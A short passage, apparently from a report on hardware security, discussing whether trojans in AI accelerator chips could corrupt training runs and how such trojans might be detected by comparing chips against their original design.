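There appears to be no published demonstration of a hardware trojan corrupting a training run. Smith and Ingram also cite no confirmed trojan in a working AI accelerator, though a victim might never discover or disclose one. IEEE's *Hidden Weaknesses* notes that published attacks on accelerators also aim to deny service or extract information. Trojans of these kinds leave the gradients correct, so no aggregation rule can stop them.

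If every chip carries the same trojan, finding it in one chip exposes it in all of them, which is not true of random defects. A company could take apart a few GPUs and compare their circuits with the original design, but this works only if the trojan was added at the fab. Warnecke and colleagues point out that if it was already in the design or in a licensed block, there is no clean version for comparison, and inspectors would have to work out what unfamiliar circuitry does among billions of transistors.
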